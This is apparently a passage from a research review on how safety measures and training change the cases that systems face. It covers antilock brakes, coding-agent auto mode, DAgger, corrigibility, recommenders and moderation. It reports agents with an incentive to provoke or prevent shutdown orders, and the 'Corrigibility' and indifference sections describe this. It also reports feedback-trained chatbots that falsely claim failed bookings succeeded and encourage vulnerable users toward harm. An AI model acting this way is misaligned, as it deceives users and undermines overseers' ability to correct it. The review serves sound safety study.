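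Other researchers disputed how large the effect was. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and vehicle standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of compensation.

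*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial in Munich that came closer to isolating the effect. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which stop the wheels locking when a driver brakes hard. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and identified several ways drivers might compensate, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

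Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* found that cars with and without antilock brakes had similar overall crash rates but different kinds of crash. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm.

Drivers can start having different types of crash without becoming careless. In US data that Evans analysed, cars with antilock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react, which could explain both figures without any change in how people drive.

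Direct observations of driving are also mixed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* found that taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely, but it found no link with speed. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people cars for one month with antilock brakes and one month without. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration or following distance.

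The results may conflict partly because people can only compensate for a safety measure they know about. In a US survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, or whether their own car had them. Hedlund reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), that compensation depends on how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

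All four make users of coding agents more likely to compensate. Anthropic announced auto mode prominently and told users that it catches dangerous commands more often than people do. Users save time by supervising less, and they choose which tasks to hand over.

### Do safer agents get riskier work?

If users trust an agent more because it has become safer, they may give it access to more important systems or let it run unsupervised for longer. Dangerous situations could then become more common even if the agent handles each one better.

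There is good evidence that people are delegating more. In Anthropic's February study, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Across the agents that customers build with Claude, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex.

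These figures don't show that safety improvements caused people to take more risks. Longer turns may reflect more capable models, more ambitious users or changes to the product. The increase was smooth across model releases, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and people find it harder to approve every step when a task has many steps.

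Anthropic's August report allows a rough estimate of how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit of auto mode. The company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If auto mode caused that difference, flagged sessions would have to become about 2.6 times as common to cancel the benefit, assuming the average harm stays the same. The 25% increase in submitted code changes is far smaller, but it measures output rather than exposure to danger.

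A serious weakness of the comparison is that users chose their own mode. People working on critical systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The percentages also leave out how often sessions were flagged in each mode, so they don't show which mode caused less harm in total.

The staggered change of default offers a better comparison. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on other plans but kept it optional for Enterprise customers. If users on those other plans then started giving Claude Code riskier tasks and Enterprise users did not, that would be evidence of risk compensation. The comparison would need to cover all sessions, not only flagged ones.

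## When the system itself causes or avoids the cases it was trained on

An agent that acts over many steps partly determines the situations it faces later, even if its users never change their behaviour. If a coding agent edits the wrong file early in a task, it may spend later steps trying to fix test failures it caused. An agent can cause edge cases by accident, when one error leads to another, or because its training rewarded it for causing them.

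### How small errors compound

In *imitation learning*, the developer records what an expert does in each situation and trains the system to do the same. A good expert rarely makes mistakes, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from one. After its first mistake, the system may reach a situation unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a system that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. If it were just as accurate in the situations it reaches by itself, it would make only Tε.

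The square appears because one mistake can spoil every later step. In the extreme case, the system gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Doubling the length of the task then doubles both the number of chances to make that first mistake and the number of steps it can spoil. With an error rate of 0.1%, the system would make 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, almost four times as many.

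The contrast is starker with an error rate of 1%:

| What happens after a mistake | Average mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The system stays as accurate as before (Tε) | 1 |
| Each output depends on the previous one, and a second error can cancel the first | 29 |
| The system gets every later step wrong | 37 |
| Theoretical limit (T²ε) | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a sequence-prediction problem. The limit of 100 allows a mistake at every step, so it rules nothing out for a task of this length and difficulty.

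### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice on the situations that the learner actually gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first version of the system to copy the recorded actions.
2. The system performs the task itself, and the developer records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
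3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new version on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the version that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps. Otherwise a weak first version may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

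Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. An ordinary imitator kept falling off no matter how much expert driving it trained on, because the expert's laps were all alike. The DAgger version almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the ordinary imitator often got stuck right up against them. DAgger's early versions got stuck there too, so the expert could demonstrate the way out.

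The benefit depends on whether mistakes are reversible. DAgger's guarantee limits the system's extra loss, compared with the expert's, to roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most loss one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 1 if each mistake loses one step, but 100 if a single mistake can ruin the whole task. An expert can teach an agent to repair a bad edit but not to restore a database whose only copy was deleted, so training for irreversible actions has to stop the case from arising.

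### Why recovery training changes how often recoveries are needed

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step. Once off course, it has a probability c of getting back at each step. In the long run,

share of steps spent off course = 1% / (1% + c)

If c is 1%, the agent spends half its time off course. If recovery training raises c to 50%, that share falls to 2%, which makes the edge case 25 times rarer per step. But the number of separate incidents almost doubles, from 0.5 to about 0.98 per 100 steps, because an agent that has recovered can go off course again.

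The training data change as well. A log of 10,000 steps would contain about 5,000 off-course steps before the training and 200 afterwards. DAgger keeps the earlier examples, so the next version doesn't have to learn recovery from those 200 alone.

### Compounding errors in coding agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They compared two coding agents with the expert model the agents had learned to imitate, using repeated runs on ten bug-fixing tasks. The gap between agent and expert narrowed slightly until about the tenth turn, grew sharply until the thirtieth, and then grew more slowly.

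To correct this, they let the student start a task and had the expert take over at a random point. If the run fixed the bug, they trained the student on the expert's part. The larger of two student models solved 4.6 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, when trained on 961 of these rescues plus 961 complete expert demonstrations than when trained on about 2,000 demonstrations alone. The best version solved 40.0%. When the student also trained on its own part of each rescued run, it solved only 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it started with. The student needed to see its own mistakes followed by the expert's corrections, without learning to imitate the mistakes.

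In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether the student or the expert would act at each turn of a task. A small model trained this way solved 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation and 11.2% before either kind of training.

Their breakdown of failures also shows training changing how often a case arises. Before training, the model got stuck in a repetitive loop and submitted nothing in about 36 of 466 tasks. After the DAgger-style training, this happened in about two. Loops still rose from 16% to 23% of the runs without a submission, because other failures to submit fell by an even larger proportion. Ordinary imitation also reduced the number of loops to about three, so DAgger accounts for little of the drop.

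Both groups trained agents to fix bugs. Their results suggest that recovery training could also keep agents out of dangerous situations, but neither group tested that.

### When causing a case pays

DAgger rewards a system for matching the expert, so the racing system gained nothing by falling off the track. But if a developer gave an agent extra reward for every successful recovery, the agent could get more reward by going off course on purpose. An agent causes cases in this way only if it can influence whether they arise, its training rewards causing them, and it has learned to do so.

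An agent might receive a reward of 10 for finishing its task, 12 for stopping when someone orders it to, and nothing if it ignores the order. The developer might have chosen the higher reward for stopping because earlier agents kept working after a stop order. The new agent always obeys, but if no order would otherwise come, it also gains by provoking one whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 2. If an order would have come anyway with probability p, provoking one for certain benefits the agent only if the penalty is less than 2(1 − p).

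If obeying earned 8 instead, the agent would still obey, but it would give up as much as 2 units of reward to prevent an order that was otherwise certain. Both agents would pass a test that gave the order and checked whether they stopped. In use, this agent would receive too few stop orders, while the other would receive too many.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. If the reward for shutting down is too high, an agent that maximises its expected reward will accept some loss to make a shutdown more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to press its own off button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

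*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this problem is not so serious, and that an AI that wants to shut down could even be safer. If it had access to its own off button, it would press it. The desire to shut down could also serve as a tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would turn itself off instead of doing harm. In the example, an accessible button makes stopping almost effortless, so the agent has no reason to provoke anyone. But it also has no reason to finish its task for 10 when it can stop for 12. A developer who wanted any work from it would have to put the button out of reach, and provoking people might then be the easiest way to get it pressed.

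### The indifference proposal and its defects

The obvious correction is to pay 10 in both cases. In a real task, however, the value of carrying on changes as the work goes well or badly, so a fixed payment would soon be wrong. The *indifference* proposal, which Armstrong (2010) described in *Utility indifference*, adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that receives a stop order gets

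score for shutting down + A − B

where A is the payoff that the agent could expect if no order came, and B is the shutdown score that it could expect if one did. Both depend on what the agent has done so far. The average payoff is then A whether or not the order comes, so the agent won't pay anything merely to make an order more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found two serious defects. The first is that the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey a stop order would take slightly longer. If the machines kept running after a stop order, the agent's shutdown score would fall. But the agent expects this, so B is lower by the same amount and the loss cancels out. The agent therefore skips the extra work, however dangerous the machines would be.

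The second defect brings back the original problem. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the stop button on tails, it avoids a stop order only when the coin lands heads. A is now 10, and the agent receives 10 on average even when it stops. The arm doubles its expected payoff and raises the frequency of stop orders from zero to one half. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would stop it.

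Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating A might fix the second defect, but that the first would be harder to fix. Their proofs concern an ideal agent that maximises a known payoff. The proofs show that a reward can favour causing stop orders, which is the second condition, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system learns to cause them.

### Learners that change their own inputs

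Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran such experiments on small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour with enough capacity and training. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a whole point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues wanted the learner to ignore its effect on the future, so they trained it on each round's reward alone. As intended, ordinary learners defected.

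They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. When selection happened, learners that had already been cooperating tended to have higher scores, because each was benefiting from its own previous move. Selection therefore rewarded an influence on the future that individual learners had no incentive to exert. Selection was not the only cause of the problem, since Q-learning, a standard method, also kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

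Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving the learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one. Cooperation fell close to normal levels, although in one setting learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

The next experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those from population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally, so better accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Moving learners between environments did not help here.

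The small game satisfies all three conditions, although Krueger and colleagues built in the first two. The recommender result supports the same conclusion, but its simulated users were designed to be easy to influence. A company that releases several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is applying a similar selection step, and may also select for effects on users that it never meant to reward.

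### Penalising changes in what people want

A developer could instead measure the changes a system causes and penalise them during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences could change. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them towards those preferences.

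Carroll and colleagues scored each recommendation by the user's current preferences, by the preferences the user started with, and by the "natural" preferences the user would have developed if recommendations were random. They trained the penalised recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally, and the others on the first score alone.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
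|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, but it showed people things they would not originally have wanted. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. The short-term recommender had no reason to plan a shift in preferences but still caused a smaller one, so an agent can influence a case without being rewarded for doing so.

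The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its high total is partly a matter of definition. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users.

A real developer would have to estimate from logs how users' preferences change. To test this, Carroll and colleagues trained a user model on 7,500 recorded sequences of choices and used it in place of the true simulation. The penalty worked nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised recommender. The user model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one, estimating its total at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

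Penalties also discourage good changes. If a developer penalised a chatbot for any change in how often its users mentioned suicide, the chatbot would lose reward for helping people recover as well as for driving them away. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them, and is often better, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

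### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from recommenders to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on approval or disapproval from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

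In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to cause the situation that its safety training was supposed to prevent. It left out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. Williams, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

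In another, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The second tactic avoids the awkward case, because a user who no longer wants the ticket never finds out that the booking failed.

A third setting resembled therapy. Some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved when they got it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target users when the descriptions differed in other ways.

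This behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a model harmed all of them and nobody else, its overall failure rate would be 2%, and a random sample of 100 users would contain no victims about 13% of the time. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear).

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when it made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The second was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model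 talked more users out of booking.

These experiments show that a language model can learn to manipulate users when its training rewards manipulation, and similar behaviour appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers built that reward into the experiments. It is unknown whether real users' feedback would reward manipulation as strongly, because the researchers considered a live experiment too costly and possibly unethical.

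Later work on sycophancy offers some evidence from real products. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's decisions to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. It also describes reports of chatbots that kept affirming people's delusions while those people said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing. If such replies make delusions worse, the chatbot helps cause the crises that its safety training prepares it for. The reports cannot show how often this happens, or whether the same people would have become as ill without the chatbot.

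It is also unclear how much of the flattery comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's human preference data that found agreement with a user's views to be among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. So real feedback rewards sycophancy to some extent. But an earlier study found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, though a later attempt to reproduce this with OpenAI's models failed. A deployed model may flatter people because feedback taught it to, or because it had already learned to from the text it was trained on.

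## Evidence from recommender systems and content moderation

Social networks and video sites use *recommender systems* to choose which posts, videos or songs each person sees, and moderators to remove or hide material that breaks the rules. Users, creators and whole communities have had years to adapt to both, so these platforms have dealt with adaptation for much longer than chatbot developers have.

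Some platforms also publish prevalence figures. Facebook reported that hate speech accounted for 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views in the third quarter of 2020, and 3 of every 10,000 a year later. Prevalence is measured in views rather than posts, so changes in ranking alone can lower it. If Facebook showed each hateful post to 70% fewer people, prevalence would fall by about 70% even if users went on posting as before. Researchers therefore have to study users' behavior directly to learn whether it changed.

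### Users who try to train the algorithm

Most recommenders are built on the assumption that a person who presses "like" on a song would have done so whichever system had picked it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

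Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random throughout, regardless of what participants did, and only the instructions differed. Half the participants read that the player was learning their tastes and would recommend music to them at the end, while the other half read that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, each participant also received one of three messages at random: that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, that it would pay more attention to listening time, or nothing new.

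People who thought that likes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time did. Participants who received no new information fell in between. The lower figure is more informative because the message about listening time did not mention likes. Those participants seem to have inferred that pressing the button would achieve less, which is hard to explain as mere obedience to the experimenters. They may also have varied their listening time more from song to song, but the evidence for this was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

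Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds and spent roughly 18% less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening to give the algorithm more information. This group did not respond more strongly to the messages about what the algorithm tracked, although Cen and colleagues had thought it might. They suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence a recommender, and press the like button more often whatever the instructions emphasise.

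Both older and younger participants adapted. The prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users to rate 1.5 more.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described acting strategically on the services they use every day, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. One person had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. Others browsed privately, kept several accounts or avoided clicking on things they wanted to see. The 47% figure is rough because the question gave examples of such behaviour, and because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

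The experiment was short and covered only music, and participants were told what the algorithm tracked, which real platforms rarely disclose. Even so, it shows how much logged behaviour can change when tastes and content stay the same. An analyst who saw only the likes and dislikes might have concluded that one group had much stronger opinions about music.

Users can also train a recommender without meaning to. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that X's feed favours posts that clash with users' values. The researchers suggest this happens because people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest. If so, a user who argues with offensive posts will see more of them, even though the user's tastes have not changed.

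### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

Ranking also affects the people who make the content. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from engagement-based ranking which kinds of posts spread, and that this gradually changes what content is available. On this view, a platform that stops rewarding a kind of video should eventually get fewer videos of that kind.

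In 2019, YouTube stopped recommending many *borderline* videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos that claim the earth is flat. It did not take them down. YouTube said the change would apply to less than 1% of its content, and that people could still find the videos by searching or see them recommended if they subscribed to the channels that posted them.

According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, more than 30 changes in 2019 cut the time Americans spent watching borderline videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" by an average of 70%. YouTube calculated this by comparing four weeks in September and October with the period when it first took action.

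That large drop covers only one route to the videos. Suppose recommendations from channels people did not subscribe to had supplied 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, and subscriptions, searches and links on other sites had supplied the other 60. A 70% cut in viewing from those recommendations would remove 28 hours. If viewers then made up half of those hours through the other routes, total borderline viewing would fall by only 14%. YouTube says borderline content makes up a fraction of 1% of what people watch, but a single figure for the total does not show how much it fell.

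The 70% figure doesn't measure what creators did, either. Some may have stopped making such videos, which would support Clementson's argument. Others may have toned them down just enough to escape the classifier. Still others may have taken them to another site, which would be displacement.

### Coded language

When moderators look for particular words, people have a reason to use different ones. TikTok users, for example, often write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide". *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examines an earlier case, using 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Users switched to misspelt versions, like the one in the paper's title, and the spellings grew more elaborate over time.

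The posts that were hardest for Instagram to find were also the more worrying ones. The communities that used the new spellings had 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts contained more signs of self-harm and vulnerability. Counting only the original tags would have made the policy look as if it was working. Moderation may have made these communities more intense, or the most committed members may have been the ones who bothered to learn the new tags.

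### What happens after a ban

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked the forums' members through more than 100 million posts and comments. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

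The ban reduced hate speech on Reddit and did not just move it to another part of the site. However, the researchers identified hate speech from lists of words typical of the closed forums, so members who had adopted new terms would have appeared to stop using hate speech. The study also could not show what people did after leaving Reddit.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. Whether such a move reduces harm depends on how much activity falls and how much toxicity rises. If a community posted half as much but the toxic share of its posts rose from 10% to 15%,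 the number of toxic posts would still fall by a quarter.

Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline for several weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Parler's users became more likely to visit other fringe networks on a given day, by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites, counting Parler itself, did not fall, because increased activity on the other sites made up for what was lost on Parler.

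The difference is probably due to the alternatives users had. Members of the closed Reddit forums could still use the rest of Reddit if they followed its rules, and those who wanted the old community back had to rebuild it elsewhere. Parler's users lost the whole site at once, but similar networks were already open to them.

### Simulated loops between recommendations and tastes

A recommender could also change what people want, as in the simulations by Krueger, Carroll and their colleagues, and the new tastes would then shape what it recommends next. Two earlier simulations model parts of this loop using quite different assumptions about people.

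In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. The choice depended on how much they expected to enjoy the item and how high it ranked in the recommended list. The tenth item had about 16% of the weight of the first, so a user would pick it over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

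The simulation then paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in their choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender that had access to everyone's true tastes. When the system was trained only once, choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it was retrained every round on all past choices, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified, without making them happier. Users pick an item partly because it is near the top, the next model is trained on that choice as evidence of taste, and the item stays near the top. Police records can mislead a model in the same way if officers patrol where earlier records sent them. The users whose choices converged most with those of the user they were paired with generally benefited least from the system.

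Chaney and colleagues report that other assumptions about the effect of list position gave similar results. They also made a preliminary attempt to correct the training data by reweighting it, which increased users' enjoyment and made their choices less alike.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, the chance that a user clicks on an item is

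1 / (1 + e^(−interest))

where an interest of zero gives a 50% chance. A click raises the user's interest in that item by a small step, and ignoring it lowers interest by the same step. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises more often than it falls. At −1 the user clicks 27% of the time, and interest tends to fall further. Nothing pulls it back towards the middle.

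Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, a user's interest in an item eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started if the system keeps showing the item forever. This happens even with random recommendations, though slowly. Interest moved fastest when the recommender had exact information about the user's interests, and more slowly when it tried unfamiliar items. A steady supply of new items could prevent the problem by limiting how often any one item appeared.

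The loop runs away only on the assumption that people never get bored. If each click or non-click moves interest by 0.01, and each showing also brings interest 0.5% of the way back to zero, that pull is enough to cancel the average drift at any level of interest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody usually knows how real users' interests change, so experiments on people are needed to find out whether the loop runs away.

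### Tests on YouTube and X

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked whether YouTube leads people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, a group with many more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would contain. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, for example by always taking the top video in the sidebar.

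The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist material and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage when the test ended, 90 videos after the switch.

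These results count against the idea that YouTube pushes people steadily towards extremes, at least since its 2019 changes. They are weaker evidence about whether YouTube changes people's tastes, because bots don't have tastes. Earlier YouTube recommendations may also have helped form the real users' choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute most partisan viewing to what people already want, and cite the closure of Parler as a sign that demand for such content is not limited to one platform.

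Liu, Hu and colleagues, including Chaney and Stewart from the simulation with fixed tastes, ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In three of them, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on an imitation of YouTube, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations had the same political slant as the last video for some people, and two did for others.

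The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Most effects on opinions were too small to detect, and the largest clear one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed some people increasingly extreme videos and showed others videos that stayed equally extreme, and found no difference in their opinions afterwards. The average session in this research lasted about 23 minutes, and they stress that they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group.

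A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

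Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. A plausible reason, given by Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. Brown and colleagues built this kind of persistence into their version of performative prediction, where current data depend on earlier models. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which had found no effect on political attitudes, also switched the algorithm off. The two groups on X may also have differed in other ways, because 76% of participants had been on the default algorithmic feed and the rest had chosen to leave it.

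Other field experiments find that what people see over a longer period can affect their views. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways to rank social media posts and found significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, users' positive experiences and how long users were active. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign, in which participants with an incentive to follow progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. However, that experiment measured the influence of the creators, not of an algorithm that chose them.

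### Why the simulations and experiments can both be right

Chaney's simulation and Liu's experiments agree more than they seem to. In both, recommendations changed what people chose. The simulation held tastes fixed, so it could not show a change in them. The experiments tested for a change in tastes and found little.

Jiang's model predicts that tastes become extreme, but not within 23 minutes. With steps of 0.01, if a user starts with an interest of 1 and sees the same kind of item five times, the chance of a click rises on average from 73.1% to 73.6%. An experiment of ordinary size would not detect so small a change. It would take about 280 showings to raise the chance to 95%. A null result after five videos is therefore compatible with either a runaway loop or no loop.

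Each study also leaves out part of the process:

| Study | Could tastes change? | Did the recommender learn from responses? | Could creators respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Yes, in every round | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, by a fixed rule | Yes, unless it already knew the tastes | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | No, the viewers were bots | Yes, on the live site | Not measured |
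| Liu and colleagues | Yes, for about 23 minutes | No | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, for about seven weeks | Yes, on the live site | Not measured |

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds are particularly likely to miss changes in what people post (the last column), because both groups see posts by the same creators. If X's ranking had made political posts angrier across the whole site, both groups would have seen angrier posts, and comparing them would not have revealed the change. This is why Clementson thinks ranking can seriously affect what people post even when findings about persuasion are mixed.

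Averages can hide a strong effect on a few people. If slanted recommendations moved 1% of Liu's participants by 0.3 on the opinion scale and no one else, the average would move by 0.003, well below the 0.02 to 0.04 that the three main experiments could reliably detect. That sensitivity would be enough for most questions about public opinion, but edge cases are rare by definition, and a small group may account for most of them.

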